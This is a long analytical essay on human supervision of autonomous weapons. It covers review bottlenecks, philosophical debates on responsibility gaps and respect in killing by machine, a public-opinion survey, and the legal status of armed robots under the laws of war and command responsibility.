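Suppose 200 drones each find a target at the same moment, and one operator must review each one for approval. If each review takes 30 seconds, she will need 100 minutes to review them all. If the targets will move within 10 minutes, she can review only 20 of them in time.

Suppose also that 20 of the 200 targets are wrong, and that in a full review she rejects 80% of the wrong targets and none of the right ones. The table shows the average results of four ways to deal with the shortage of time. The error rates are invented.

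| Choice | Full reviews | Strikes on right targets | Strikes on wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike only what she has reviewed | 20 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Use ten operators | 200 | 180 | 4 |
| Approve in groups of ten | 0 | Up to 180 | Up to 20 |
| Strike everything she has not vetoed | 20 | 180 | 18.4 |

The first choice keeps the error rate low but spares 162 correct targets, some of which may later kill soldiers on the operator's side. Using ten operators avoids that loss if the army can train them all and get usable pictures to them. They would help much less if they all saw the same misleading picture (a form of correlated failure).

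If she approves targets in groups, she has three seconds for each one. About 13 of the 20 groups would contain at least one wrong target, so rejecting every flawed group would leave only about 70 strikes. She would be under strong pressure to let some errors through. If she can only veto strikes, her reviews are as good as in the first case, but nobody looks at the other 180 targets before the drones strike them. Someone could describe all four arrangements as human supervision.

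Much of the difficulty in supervising drones comes from review requests arriving together. If 200 drones each sent one request every two hours, an operator would receive 100 requests an hour. An operator who can complete 120 reviews an hour could keep up if those requests were evenly spaced.

### Is control an illusion?

Hill and Gerras, professors at the U.S. Army War College, argued in 2024 that people can't really control fast AI-enabled warfare. They expect sensors and autonomous machines to produce more decisions than people can handle, with each delay making the next recommendation more out of date. Officers will look for ways to relieve the pressure. They may bundle many small decisions into one approval, accept recommendations without proper checks, or change the system's settings without permission, for example to let it handle more decisions automatically. The army will still say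 that a human is in the loop, but the machine will be making most of the choices.

The table supports much of this. Group approval is the bundling described above, and it leaves the operator knowing much less about each strike. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that people can't easily verify the recommendations of such programs under time pressure.

But the argument assumes that officers can't give themselves more time to decide. The Patriot crew couldn't, because they thought a missile was coming at them. A command post that sends drones to attack radars usually can, since it decides when to launch and could release the drones in groups of twenty. It would lose some surprise, and some of the radars would move or switch off. Those losses may be serious, but an army that won't accept them has chosen speed over supervision. Approvals are much more likely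 to become a formality in missile defence, where the enemy sets the pace, than in planned attacks.

A system can also be designed to hold fire when time runs out, so that a backlog leads to missed targets rather than unchecked strikes. An army could lock the settings that Hill and Gerras worry about and record every attempt to change them. The Cove proposes that a second person approve higher-risk strikes, that the operator and commander read the program's confidence score and data sources aloud, and that units review strikes afterwards. It also proposes five questions for the legal officer. In its example, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and the lawyer has 30 of those seconds, or six per question. The procedure is sensible, but it needs more time than that.

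Training is a reasonable response to the Patriot cases, since those crews had practised recognising threats much more than false alarms. The West Point results are also encouraging, though nobody has shown that training caused them. However, neither training nor design can enable an operator to complete a 30-second check in three seconds.

Hill and Gerras think that militaries will probably let machines make lethal decisions, and that a machine built to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a hurried human with an AI adviser. The second claim needs separate evidence, because a machine's recommendations don't get any better when human supervision fails. In the last part of their series, Hill and Gerras (2024) call for arms control measures on such systems.

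### A mistake with a human in full control

An experienced person near the fighting can still misjudge when to fire, though supporters of human approval sometimes assume otherwise. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

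Ramos had good information, elite soldiers and air support, and no software made the decision for him. Although he was close to the fight, he faced the same difficulty as the Patriot crew, because all the evidence supported the same conclusion. The three reports may not have been the separate checks they appeared to be, since the intercepts may have led everyone to expect the enemy, and a sniper who expects fighters is more likely to see them.

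He still opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, though he thinks they may work in the open ocean or at high altitude. He argues that soldiers use context to infer intent, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb, while a computer can only compare pixels with patterns it has learned. That may be true, but his own case doesn't show it, because human judgement failed and no machine faced the same choice. He accepts that software able to flag contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. The case therefore supports having machines check human decisions at least as strongly as it supports human supervision of machines.

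He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. An approval can establish who will answer for a strike without making the strike more accurate, so an army shouldn't assume that having one of these benefits means it has the other.

### The local unit and the central post

The lieutenant with one robot in a lane has a good chance of supervising it well if the robot asks before it fires. She gets few requests, and she can look down the lane herself instead of relying only on the robot's camera. Ukrainian turrets that alert an operator and wait for a decision work similarly, although a remote operator may see only the turret's camera feed.

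If the robot fires by itself and she can only veto its shots, much of this advantage disappears, because she may not reach the switch in time. She also has thirty soldiers to lead, perhaps under fire and after a night without sleep, so the robot may need an operator with no other job.

The command post is easier to supervise when people choose the targets in advance. Its staff can spend days on a list of fixed radars, comparing several kinds of sensor and consulting a lawyer, without being under fire. Few platoons could check a target as thoroughly. The local unit is easier to supervise when the weapons find targets during the attack, because hundreds of requests may reach a few officers at the command post who know each place only through the program's data. The post could still handle these requests if it released drones in small batches, had enough reviewers, and had the drones hold fire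 by default when nobody answered.

An army could test human supervision under either arrangement by mixing known false targets with real ones in exercises, at a realistic pace and late in a long shift, and comparing how often supervisors reject each kind. If they reject false targets no more often than real ones, their approval is not making the strikes more accurate.

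## Whether a machine can take a soldier's moral place

An officer who approves a strike can be held responsible for it, and so can a soldier who decides alone to shoot. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that soldier's job, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible for what it does. Some also think that using a machine to kill people wrongs them even when the machine makes no mistakes.

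### Sparrow's argument

The argument that most later writers respond to comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew what the soldiers were doing and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument has five steps:

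1. People can fight a war justly only if they can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths they cause.
2. The programmers are not responsible. If they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
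3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets, because she did not control the choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and punishment has to make the offender suffer.
5. Nobody is left, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He thinks that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds a practical reason, that courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them. He accepts that no one may be to blame for an individual accident, but objects to weapons that typically leave no one to hold responsible. Later writers call this a responsibility gap.

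The third step is harder to defend. A commander who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands off target, because she accepted that risk. Sparrow says the same about the autonomous weapons of his time, but he thinks the comparison fails once a machine acts on something like its own beliefs and values and can revise them. Most weapons in service are far from being able to do this. The radar-hunting Harpy, for example, has no aims of its own to revise.

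Sparrow compares these future machines to child soldiers. A child is too independent for the adult giving orders to fully control what happens, but not mature enough to bear the blame. A child assassin might find a particular victim more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, so unreliability isn't the main problem. Sparrow expects robots to stay in this intermediate condition for the foreseeable future. If a robot ever became able to bear blame and truly suffer, people would have to care about its death as they do about a soldier's, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

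### Who answers for the machine's mistakes

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted and armed children. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Simpson and Müller accept that a killing by a child can leave nobody fully responsible, as in the 1993 murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out, which is what an army does with its robots.

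Kony wanted unjust killings, so he is easier to blame than a careful commander whose robot does something terrible. Simpson and Müller reply that negligence is enough to make someone responsible. Someone who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is responsible for the crash. This argument applies to a commander who uses a weapon she has reason to distrust, but not to one whose well-tested robot shoots a farmer when she has used it exactly as the manual says.

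For such cases they borrow the idea of tolerance from engineering. Suppose a bridge has a public limit of 5 tons. If a 7-ton truck brings it down, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, nobody may be to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

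With a weapon, public authorities would set the required reliability, engineers would build to that standard, and commanders would stay within the stated conditions of use. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their part, a robot might still attack, say, one civilian for every hundred fighters, and nobody would be to blame for the attacks on civilians.

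Simpson and Müller accept this smaller gap on two conditions. The robots must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. If human troops would probably kill 30 civilians in taking a town, and a force with robots would probably kill 20, the robots meet the first condition. If better cameras would reduce the number to 12, the army must fit them to meet the second. The side with the robots gains more, because its soldiers stay out of danger, but the civilians gain too. Simpson and Müller compare the civilians to villagers below a new dam, who face a new risk that the dam will collapse but a lower overall risk of drowning.

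This is a good answer for a robot that misreads its sensors, because such a robot is a lot like a bridge in a flood. It is weaker for Sparrow's original case, because his aircraft understood that the soldiers were surrendering and bombed them anyway.

Other philosophers dispute the claim that the commander lacks control. Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a group that had surrendered. She controlled whether to take the risk that it would bomb someone it shouldn't, even though she didn't control whether it bombed that group. People already hold each other responsible for risks of this kind. If a man sets off a machine that kills one of two captives at random, he is responsible for the death even though he didn't choose which captive died. A person can also be answerable for a risk without deserving blame. The head of a mountain rescue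 team who sends rangers out in bad weather owes an explanation to the family of a ranger who dies, even if the decision was right.

This seems to meet Sparrow's demand that relatives learn who was responsible and why. It doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment, which depends on what the commander knew and how carefully she decided.

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that it is incoherent to think a machine could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. In his view, the machine only carries out conditional instructions that people gave it earlier, so those people are the ones who kill. In a blog post for the Uehiro Centre, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), he writes that there are "no killer robots, just us". He is probably right about current weapons, but the idea isn't obviously incoherent, because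 children do seem to make real decisions for which they are not fully responsible. A machine's behaviour is also harder to trace to anyone's instructions when the machine has learned it from data.

Institutions can do much to keep responsibility clear. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), argues that any accountability gap comes from a deliberate or negligent choice by the institution, not from the technology. A machine can log what it detected and which options it rejected, which a frightened soldier usually can't reconstruct as fully. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, expects such weapons to make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. Filler points out that a log is only evidence, and somebody still has to answer for what it records. His model is the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses her command after a negligent collision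 even if she was asleep at the time.

Sparrow's worry about fairness to commanders has less force when the penalty is milder, though, and losing a command is much milder than a murder conviction. (What the law could charge a commander with is a separate question.) An army could reduce the unfairness by telling commanders in advance which failures they will answer for, and by letting them refuse a weapon they don't understand.

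### Killing for the right reasons

Suppose the machines hardly ever made mistakes. A responsibility gap would then matter much less, since there would be few wrongful deaths to explain. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections that would survive even then. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about their paper from the same year, sets out the first one:

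1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to rules.
2. They can't.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

The second premise has support from philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that any moral code, however subtle, will eventually give an answer that seems wrong when someone applies it mechanically. For instance, a rule against shooting unarmed people would protect a spotter directing mortar fire by telephone.

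The first premise is more doubtful. The blog post replies that a machine can learn from large numbers of examples without anyone writing down the principles. That reply has become stronger since 2015, because the most capable AI systems now learn this way and can discuss a difficult moral case in detail. That ability doesn't settle whether they exercise judgement or only produce the same answers as people who do.

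The second objection from Purves and his colleagues would apply even if the answers were always the same. They hold that people who kill in war should act for the right reasons, and that a machine does not act for reasons. They compare it to a sociopath who follows the rules of war but gives no weight to the lives he takes. Many people would object to an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if they shot only lawful targets.

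The usual reply is that civilians care more about surviving than about the motives of whoever spares them. In an example from the blog post, a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the situation, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, soldiers like him would pick 200 wrong targets and the machines would pick 50. It is hard to justify the additional 150 deaths on the grounds that the soldiers meant well.

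Purves and his colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish mistakes about facts, such as taking a camera for a gun, and mistakes in execution, such as reacting too late, from mistakes of moral judgement. They allow that machines might make far fewer mistakes of the first two kinds, and that this could outweigh their objection. Two of them later noted that a machine that can't kill for good reasons can't kill for bad ones either, so the objection would favour machines over any army whose soldiers mostly fight out of hatred.

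### Respect between enemies

The dignity objection concerns the person who is killed. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that even an attack should express a relationship between two people, in which the attacker aims at someone as an enemy soldier, for something that person is doing. Sparrow argues that if a robot picks the target, nobody has really decided that this person should die, and that this is profoundly disrespectful.

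*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) replies that accepted weapons are no different. An artillery crew that shells a trench also knows nothing about the individuals in it. Nagel was mainly concerned with what an attack is aimed at, and a robot that fires only on armed fighters is aiming at them as fighters. It might even show them more respect than a tired soldier would, if it stopped firing more reliably when they surrendered.

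Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, agree that these earlier objections are flawed and try to repair them. They first ask why soldiers may kill each other at all. On their account, soldiers who enlist can be thought of as giving up part of their right not to be attacked, but only towards enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. In return, they gain permission to attack those soldiers. This is why a soldier has no moral complaint against an enemy who wounds him while following the rules.

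They then argue that people can give such a permission only to someone capable of having duties. Having duties requires understanding what a life is worth to the person living it, not just obeying rules, and people learn this from having projects of their own and knowing they will die. A machine that has neither can't receive the permission. The officer who deploys it has permission to kill but can't pass it on, just as an accountant who has a client's permission to see her finances may not send the papers to another firm. So the officer wrongs everyone the machine targets, even if they are all lawful targets and the machine never makes a mistake.

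This explains why distance alone doesn't matter. Skerker and colleagues consider a missile officer on a submarine, who never sees the people he kills. He makes the decision himself and can understand how serious it is, so his targets have no complaint of this kind.

The argument depends on a disputed view of war. Many philosophers deny that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have the same permission to kill as those who defend against them. Skerker and colleagues don't try to settle that debate, since they mainly want to explain why so many people find killing by robots repugnant. They also set aside conscripts, who never volunteered for the exchange and make up a large part of many armies. Their reasoning implies that a sadist who follows every rule wrongs the soldier he shoots in a way that a normal soldier firing the same shot would not. Some readers will accept that, but it seems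 strange that the dying soldier would care about the difference.

They also concede that a weapon too simple to follow the moral rules of war by itself isn't an agent, and that the person who uses it does the killing. Their objection, like Sparrow's in 2007, is therefore to sophisticated future machines. All of these arguments depend on a machine that is independent enough to take the decision away from its commander but is not a full moral agent.

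### The case for machines that don't hate

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that armed robots could eventually behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers, and that this would reduce civilian casualties even if the robots were imperfect. The robots would feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* supports Arkin's standard that a robot must do better than the average soldier but need not be morally perfect.

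Arkin's main evidence about human conduct is a US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq, which the Surgeon General's office published in November 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by unnecessarily destroying property or hitting or kicking someone. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, cites research showing that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

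These figures are good evidence that soldiers' conduct needs improving, but we can't infer from them how well a robot would do in the same streets, because no robots were involved. Most of the mistreatment was also of a kind that a gun turret would not be in a position to commit. Soldiers' reluctance to report comrades is a reason to record what happens, which an army can do by putting cameras on weapons that people control.

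Emotion is only one cause of wrongful killing. Bad information misled both the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado and the Rangers who fired on their own men, and a machine with the same information might have fired sooner. But a robot has no life to protect, so its owners can set it to wait until a person's intentions are clear, even if it gets shot. This is an advantage over a soldier, though a remotely controlled robot has it too.

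Filler objects that Arkin's kind of argument "mistakes consistency for morality". A system that has learned to recognise hostile behaviour in a city may apply the same standard in farmland, where that behaviour does not indicate hostility. It would also be incapable of mercy, or of refusing an order out of pity. But Filler accepts that rejecting AI also has a moral downside if it could have spared civilians. Under Simpson and Müller's first condition, whether it would spare them is an empirical question, and researchers have disagreed about the likely answer.

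### What people in nine countries accept

Public opinion bears on the dignity argument because Sparrow has used surveys of public feeling to support it, though opinion can't show whether killing by machine is wrong. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran it online in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

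| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

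In every country, average support was higher for the non-lethal uses than for the lethal ones, and lowest for the autonomous lethal system. But average support for that system fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support.

People's general view of AI predicted their answers best. Support for the six uses combined was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point of willingness to use military force. People who thought AI was riskier were slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk, perhaps because they also thought it was powerful and did not want their own country to lack it.

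Respondents also said whether they thought machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Holding this view made almost no difference to support for the six uses together, but it did predict less support for the autonomous lethal system, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17, compared with +0.74 for AI's perceived benefits.

The survey used only one example for each combination, so some of the differences may come from the choice of examples. Few people would object to a safer evacuation route, for instance. Jungherr and colleagues also note that their autonomous lethal system is defensive, and they expect that an offensive one would have met stronger opposition on principle. The results suggest that many people are uneasy about killing by machine, but that most do not regard it as an insult that no army could justify.

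### The lane and the missile post

The table shows how the arguments apply to the lieutenant's robot and to the distant command post. It lists the post's radar-hunting drones separately from the long-range missiles that its officers fire at targets they have chosen.

| Argument | Robot in the lane | Drones hunting radars | Missiles at chosen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is responsible | Weak | Stronger, but still answerable | Does not apply |
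| Machines must endanger civilians less than people would | Could pass or fail | Could pass or fail | Applies only as a comparison with other weapons |
| Machines can't kill for the right reasons | Applies if the robot makes the decision | Applies to people killed at the radars, on the same condition | Does not apply |
| Soldiers gave machines no permission to kill them | Applies if the robot makes the decision | Same | Does not apply |
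| Machines feel no fear or revenge | Possibly a large benefit | Small benefit | No benefit |

The responsibility argument favours the soldier-like robot over the centrally controlled drone. If the robot shoots an old man who was handing in a rifle, the lieutenant is responsible because she chose the place, the time and the kind of target, and was watching. If a drone hits a clinic beside a launcher, the officers who launched it are responsible for the launch, but they may never have heard of the clinic. They could blame whoever wrote the target profile, who could blame the program that assigned the drone. An army can prevent much of this blame-shifting by dividing up responsibility beforehand. Neither system chooses its own aims, so neither creates the responsibility gap that Sparrow described in 2007.

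An army could also find out more easily whether the robot is safer than a person, because it could compare thousands of twenty-minute guard tasks by robots with the same tasks by human gunners. A system that controls attacks on a whole region's air defences would be harder to assess, because such attacks will be rare and each will differ from the last.

The arguments about reasons and respect give no grounds for objecting to an officer who chooses a barracks and destroys it with a missile, killing two hundred soldiers, but they may rule out a robot that shoots one armed fighter. The size of the warhead and the number of weapons are irrelevant to these arguments. In his 2016 article, Sparrow also thinks it unlikely that autonomous weapons could ethically fight infantry in towns for the foreseeable future, but he leaves room for limited uses against particular kinds of target. His view would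 count against the robot in the lane and might permit the drones.

The lieutenant's best defence is that her robot is too simple to be making the decision. It fires on a type of target she specified, in a lane she picked, so she is the one who kills. This defence gets weaker if engineers give the robot enough judgement to work out her intentions and act on them, as supporters of mission command for machines want. On these arguments, the more a machine's judgement resembles a soldier's, the harder the machine is to justify, even if it is lightly armed.

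Arkin's argument supports the opposite conclusion. Fear and revenge affect a soldier who has just lost a friend in the next street much more than an officer two hundred kilometres away, so a machine without emotions offers more benefit in the soldier's place than in the officer's. But in the soldier's place it must also distinguish a fighter from an old man with a rifle, and its lack of emotion won't make up for an inability to do so.

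## Weapon or combatant: who answers in law

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever take over a soldier's decision to kill, but such a machine's legal status is more settled. Under international humanitarian law, an armed robot is a weapon, even if it walks on two legs and does a rifleman's job.

Under the laws of war, only people can be combatants. Members of a state's armed forces have the right to fight, so an enemy who captures them must treat them as prisoners of war and can't prosecute them for lawful acts of war. They must also follow the laws of war, and courts can try them if they don't. The Third Geneva Convention, the main treaty on prisoners of war, covers several categories of "persons", which leaves out robots. An enemy who captures a robot may take it apart or use it.

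The duties in the law of war fall on people and states. Rebecca Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, cites the Pentagon's law of war manual, which places the duty of proportionality on persons, not weapons. If a shell hits a clinic, investigators ask what the gunners knew and did, not whether the shell broke the law, and the same reasoning applies to a robot.

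In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) addresses the common objection that autonomous weapons can't pick up the subtle cues that separate a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded. Wood replies that the critics misunderstand the rule of distinction, which sets duties for combatants. On this view, the lieutenant needs to know whether she can use her robot lawfully in this lane, but the robot itself doesn't need to understand who may be attacked. The reply helps her only if she has some other way to protect people the robot can't recognise. A weapon that can't recognise surrender may be lawful against submarines and still be very hard to use lawfully in a village.

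### Four comparisons

Crootof compares autonomous weapons with conventional weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals. The choice of comparison can decide the argument in advance. A weapon is lawful if people can use it lawfully, while a combatant has to act lawfully and tell lawful targets from unlawful ones itself. Crootof observes that both sides in the debate switch between the two. Supporters of a ban describe robots as bad soldiers who can't obey the law, then point out that states have banned other weapons. Opponents describe them as weapons that people can use precisely, then praise them as soldiers who never get tired or angry. The Duck of Minerva blog post *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons* similarly suggests that the case for a precautionary ban depends heavily on which picture people accept.

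Crootof thinks the comparison with conventional weapons understates how independently these machines can act. Lawyers have no settled way to approve a weapon that changes afterwards. Criminal law is also of little use when a weapon causes harm that nobody expected, and that harm may occur far from the user and long after they deployed the weapon.

Armies control human combatants, who also act independently, through training and the threat of punishment. These methods don't work on machines, because military training relies on common sense and a basic morality that people acquire by growing up in a society, and punishing a program has no deterrent effect. Comparing autonomous weapons to combatants also exaggerates the weapons' independence. An army has more control over a robot than over a soldier because it can rewrite the robot's code or switch it to a mode in which a person approves every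 shot. A hacker might also take the robot over completely.

Child soldiers, like autonomous weapons, act unpredictably, and they may be too young to form the intent that a war crime requires. Prosecutors can still always charge whoever recruited or used them, because doing so is itself a crime. States made it a crime to protect children from war, and robots don't need that protection. Using an autonomous weapon isn't a crime in itself, so prosecutors don't have the same option when one kills the wrong person.

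Crootof finds animals the closest match to autonomous weapons. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but used its own diesel tanks for practice. In battle, the dogs sought the familiar smell of Soviet tanks instead of the German ones, which ran on petrol. Handlers manage such risks by training animals extensively and limiting their use, which would also be sensible for robots. But there is almost no law on animals in war to borrow from. The only mention of animals in armed conflict that Crootof found in a humanitarian law treaty concerns booby-traps attached to them or their carcasses.

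She concludes that states need new rules to supplement the old ones. All four comparisons also suggest a single body, so they don't fit the command post's program and drones well. Her criticisms of the weapon comparison are a good reason to improve weapons law, but they don't give a machine any other legal status. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* similarly concludes that only tools wielded by operators exist today.

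### Fighting it, and surrendering to it

In *The Combatant's Stance*, Jens David Ohlin (2016) points out that the other side may have to treat such a machine as a combatant anyway. He adapts the Turing test, which a computer passes if a person exchanging messages with it can't tell it from a human. In Ohlin's version, a machine at a distance passes if it behaves in battle as a human combatant would. An enemy squad that wants to cross the lieutenant's lane has to work out what the robot is guarding, what it can see and how it will react to smoke. If the robot is sophisticated enough, attributing beliefs and aims to it, as they would to a soldier, may be the only practical way to predict what it will do.

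Ohlin doesn't claim this gives the robot a soldier's rights. He accepts that the squad might capture the robot and destroy it on the spot, and he treats the commander's liability as a separate matter. People attribute aims to chess programs without thinking they owe the programs anything. The enemy might attribute a plan to the whole program running the command post's drones, or to the officers behind it, and pay little attention to any one drone's apparent aims.

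The attitude matters most when soldiers want to give up. Ohlin says that someone facing the machine must destroy it, avoid it, or surrender to it and hope that it complies with the law. Article 40 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), which covers quarter, forbids an order that there shall be no survivors. Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he stops fighting and doesn't try to escape.

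The words "should recognise" are hard to apply when no person is watching. If they covered only what the attackers saw, an army could avoid the duty by not watching. It makes more sense to ask what a careful user would have arranged to see or built the weapon to detect. The Cove mentions an Australian research proposal called "minimally-just autonomy", which sets an ethical minimum under which weapons must learn to avoid attacking protected objects and people who signal surrender.

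Such signals would help only if the enemy knew them. A robot that recognises only two raised hands may shoot a wounded man who can lift only one. If it always holds fire when it sees raised hands, fighters may be tempted to walk past it by pretending to surrender, which is illegal. It also can't search prisoners or lead them to safety by itself, so soldiers have to come forward fairly soon.

### Command responsibility, element by element

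If the robot shoots five soldiers who have surrendered, many people would turn first to command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, even without ordering them. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I set out the duties of superiors, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, defines the criminal liability. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court. To convict the lieutenant this way, a prosecutor would have to prove several things.

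Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Article 28 covers crimes by "forces" under the commander's control, a word that might be stretched to include robots. It is much harder to call what a robot does a crime, because a war crime generally requires a guilty state of mind and a robot has none in the legal sense. Human Rights Watch (2015) therefore concludes that command responsibility would never be available for these weapons. The lieutenant would still have a duty to supervise the robot, but the prosecutor would have no subordinate's crime to connect to her failure to do so.

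The commander must also have had effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crime. In one way the lieutenant controls the robot better than she controls a corporal, because she can switch it off. But it may fire before she can react, and she can't punish it afterwards.

The test of knowledge differs slightly between the treaties. Under Additional Protocol I, the commander must have known of the breach or had information that should have led her to conclude that it was happening or about to happen. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if she should have known. A report that one corporal beat a prisoner gives a commander little reason to suspect other corporals. But if another platoon's robot has shot surrendering soldiers, a lieutenant has good reason to worry about her own, since both run the same software. Knowing that machines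 sometimes fail shouldn't be enough, just as knowing that soldiers sometimes commit crimes isn't.

Finally, the commander must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within her power, and under Article 28 the crimes must have resulted from her failure to exercise proper control. With a corporal, these measures include stopping him, reporting him and sending the case to the authorities. She can withdraw a robot and report the fault, but she can't have it court-martialled, and the engineers who may have caused the fault don't work for her.

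Some lawyers would change the doctrine of command responsibility to cover machines. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, suggested in 2013 that states might need to amend it. Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the official who acquires a weapon is responsible for what it does. Crootof objects that extending the doctrine in this way would bring criminal negligence into international law. She thinks it would be unjust to convict commanders for acts they could neither predict nor punish. Her objection is weaker for an official who had two years to test the weapon on a range than for a lieutenant who received it a week ago.

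Command responsibility still applies to the people around the machine. If a lieutenant deploys her robot because she knows it shoots surrendering soldiers, she is the subordinate who commits the crime. A company commander who knows this and does nothing could then be liable, as could a general who ignores similar conduct by subordinates at the command post.

Military writers also use the term "command responsibility" more loosely. The Cove says that an Australian commander must exercise command responsibility for AI recommendations that "they neither built nor reviewed". But a commander who authorises a recommended strike makes her own decision, and she can be responsible for it even if no subordinate has committed a crime.

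### Liability for launching the attack

The more natural charge against the lieutenant is that she carried out an unlawful attack herself. Ohlin cites Marco Sassòli, who compares her to a commander who sends a pilot to bomb a headquarters that turns out to be a kindergarten. Sassòli thinks holding the robot's commander accountable would be as fair as holding the pilot's commander accountable, because a robot is a means of attack like any other weapon.

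Deliberate crimes are fairly easy cases. Ohlin shows that courts have long dealt with people who killed through organisations. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, said that he was a cog in a machine, but an Israeli court treated him as the person who drove it. The German lawyer Claus Roxin developed this into a doctrine that the person in charge controls the crime if the organisation routinely carries out orders and can replace anyone who refuses. He has to control whether the crime happens, but not every detail of it.

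Ohlin argues that the doctrine of perpetration through another person suits autonomous weapons because, like human subordinates, they carry out orders with some discretion. Courts once applied the doctrine only if the person used as an instrument was innocent, such as a child or someone deceived about the facts. The Rome Statute drops that condition and covers crimes committed through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. A robot isn't a person, so a prosecutor might instead argue that the commander killed with a weapon. Either way, a commander who wants surrendering soldiers dead can't avoid guilt by pointing to the machine's independence.

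Someone who didn't want the result is much harder to convict. Suppose a lieutenant has a test report in which the robot shot at people with raised hands in 1 trial out of 5. She expects the enemy to surrender and uses the robot anyway. She is reckless, because she knows of the risk and accepts it. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I treats recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, as enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. The Rome Statute usually requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether intent can include recklessness.

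The crime of attacking people who are out of the fight is narrower still, because Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach only when the attacker acts "in the knowledge" that the person is *hors de combat*. A lieutenant who knows only that somebody might surrender may therefore escape conviction for killing surrendered soldiers, although the same state of mind could be enough to convict her of a crime against civilians.

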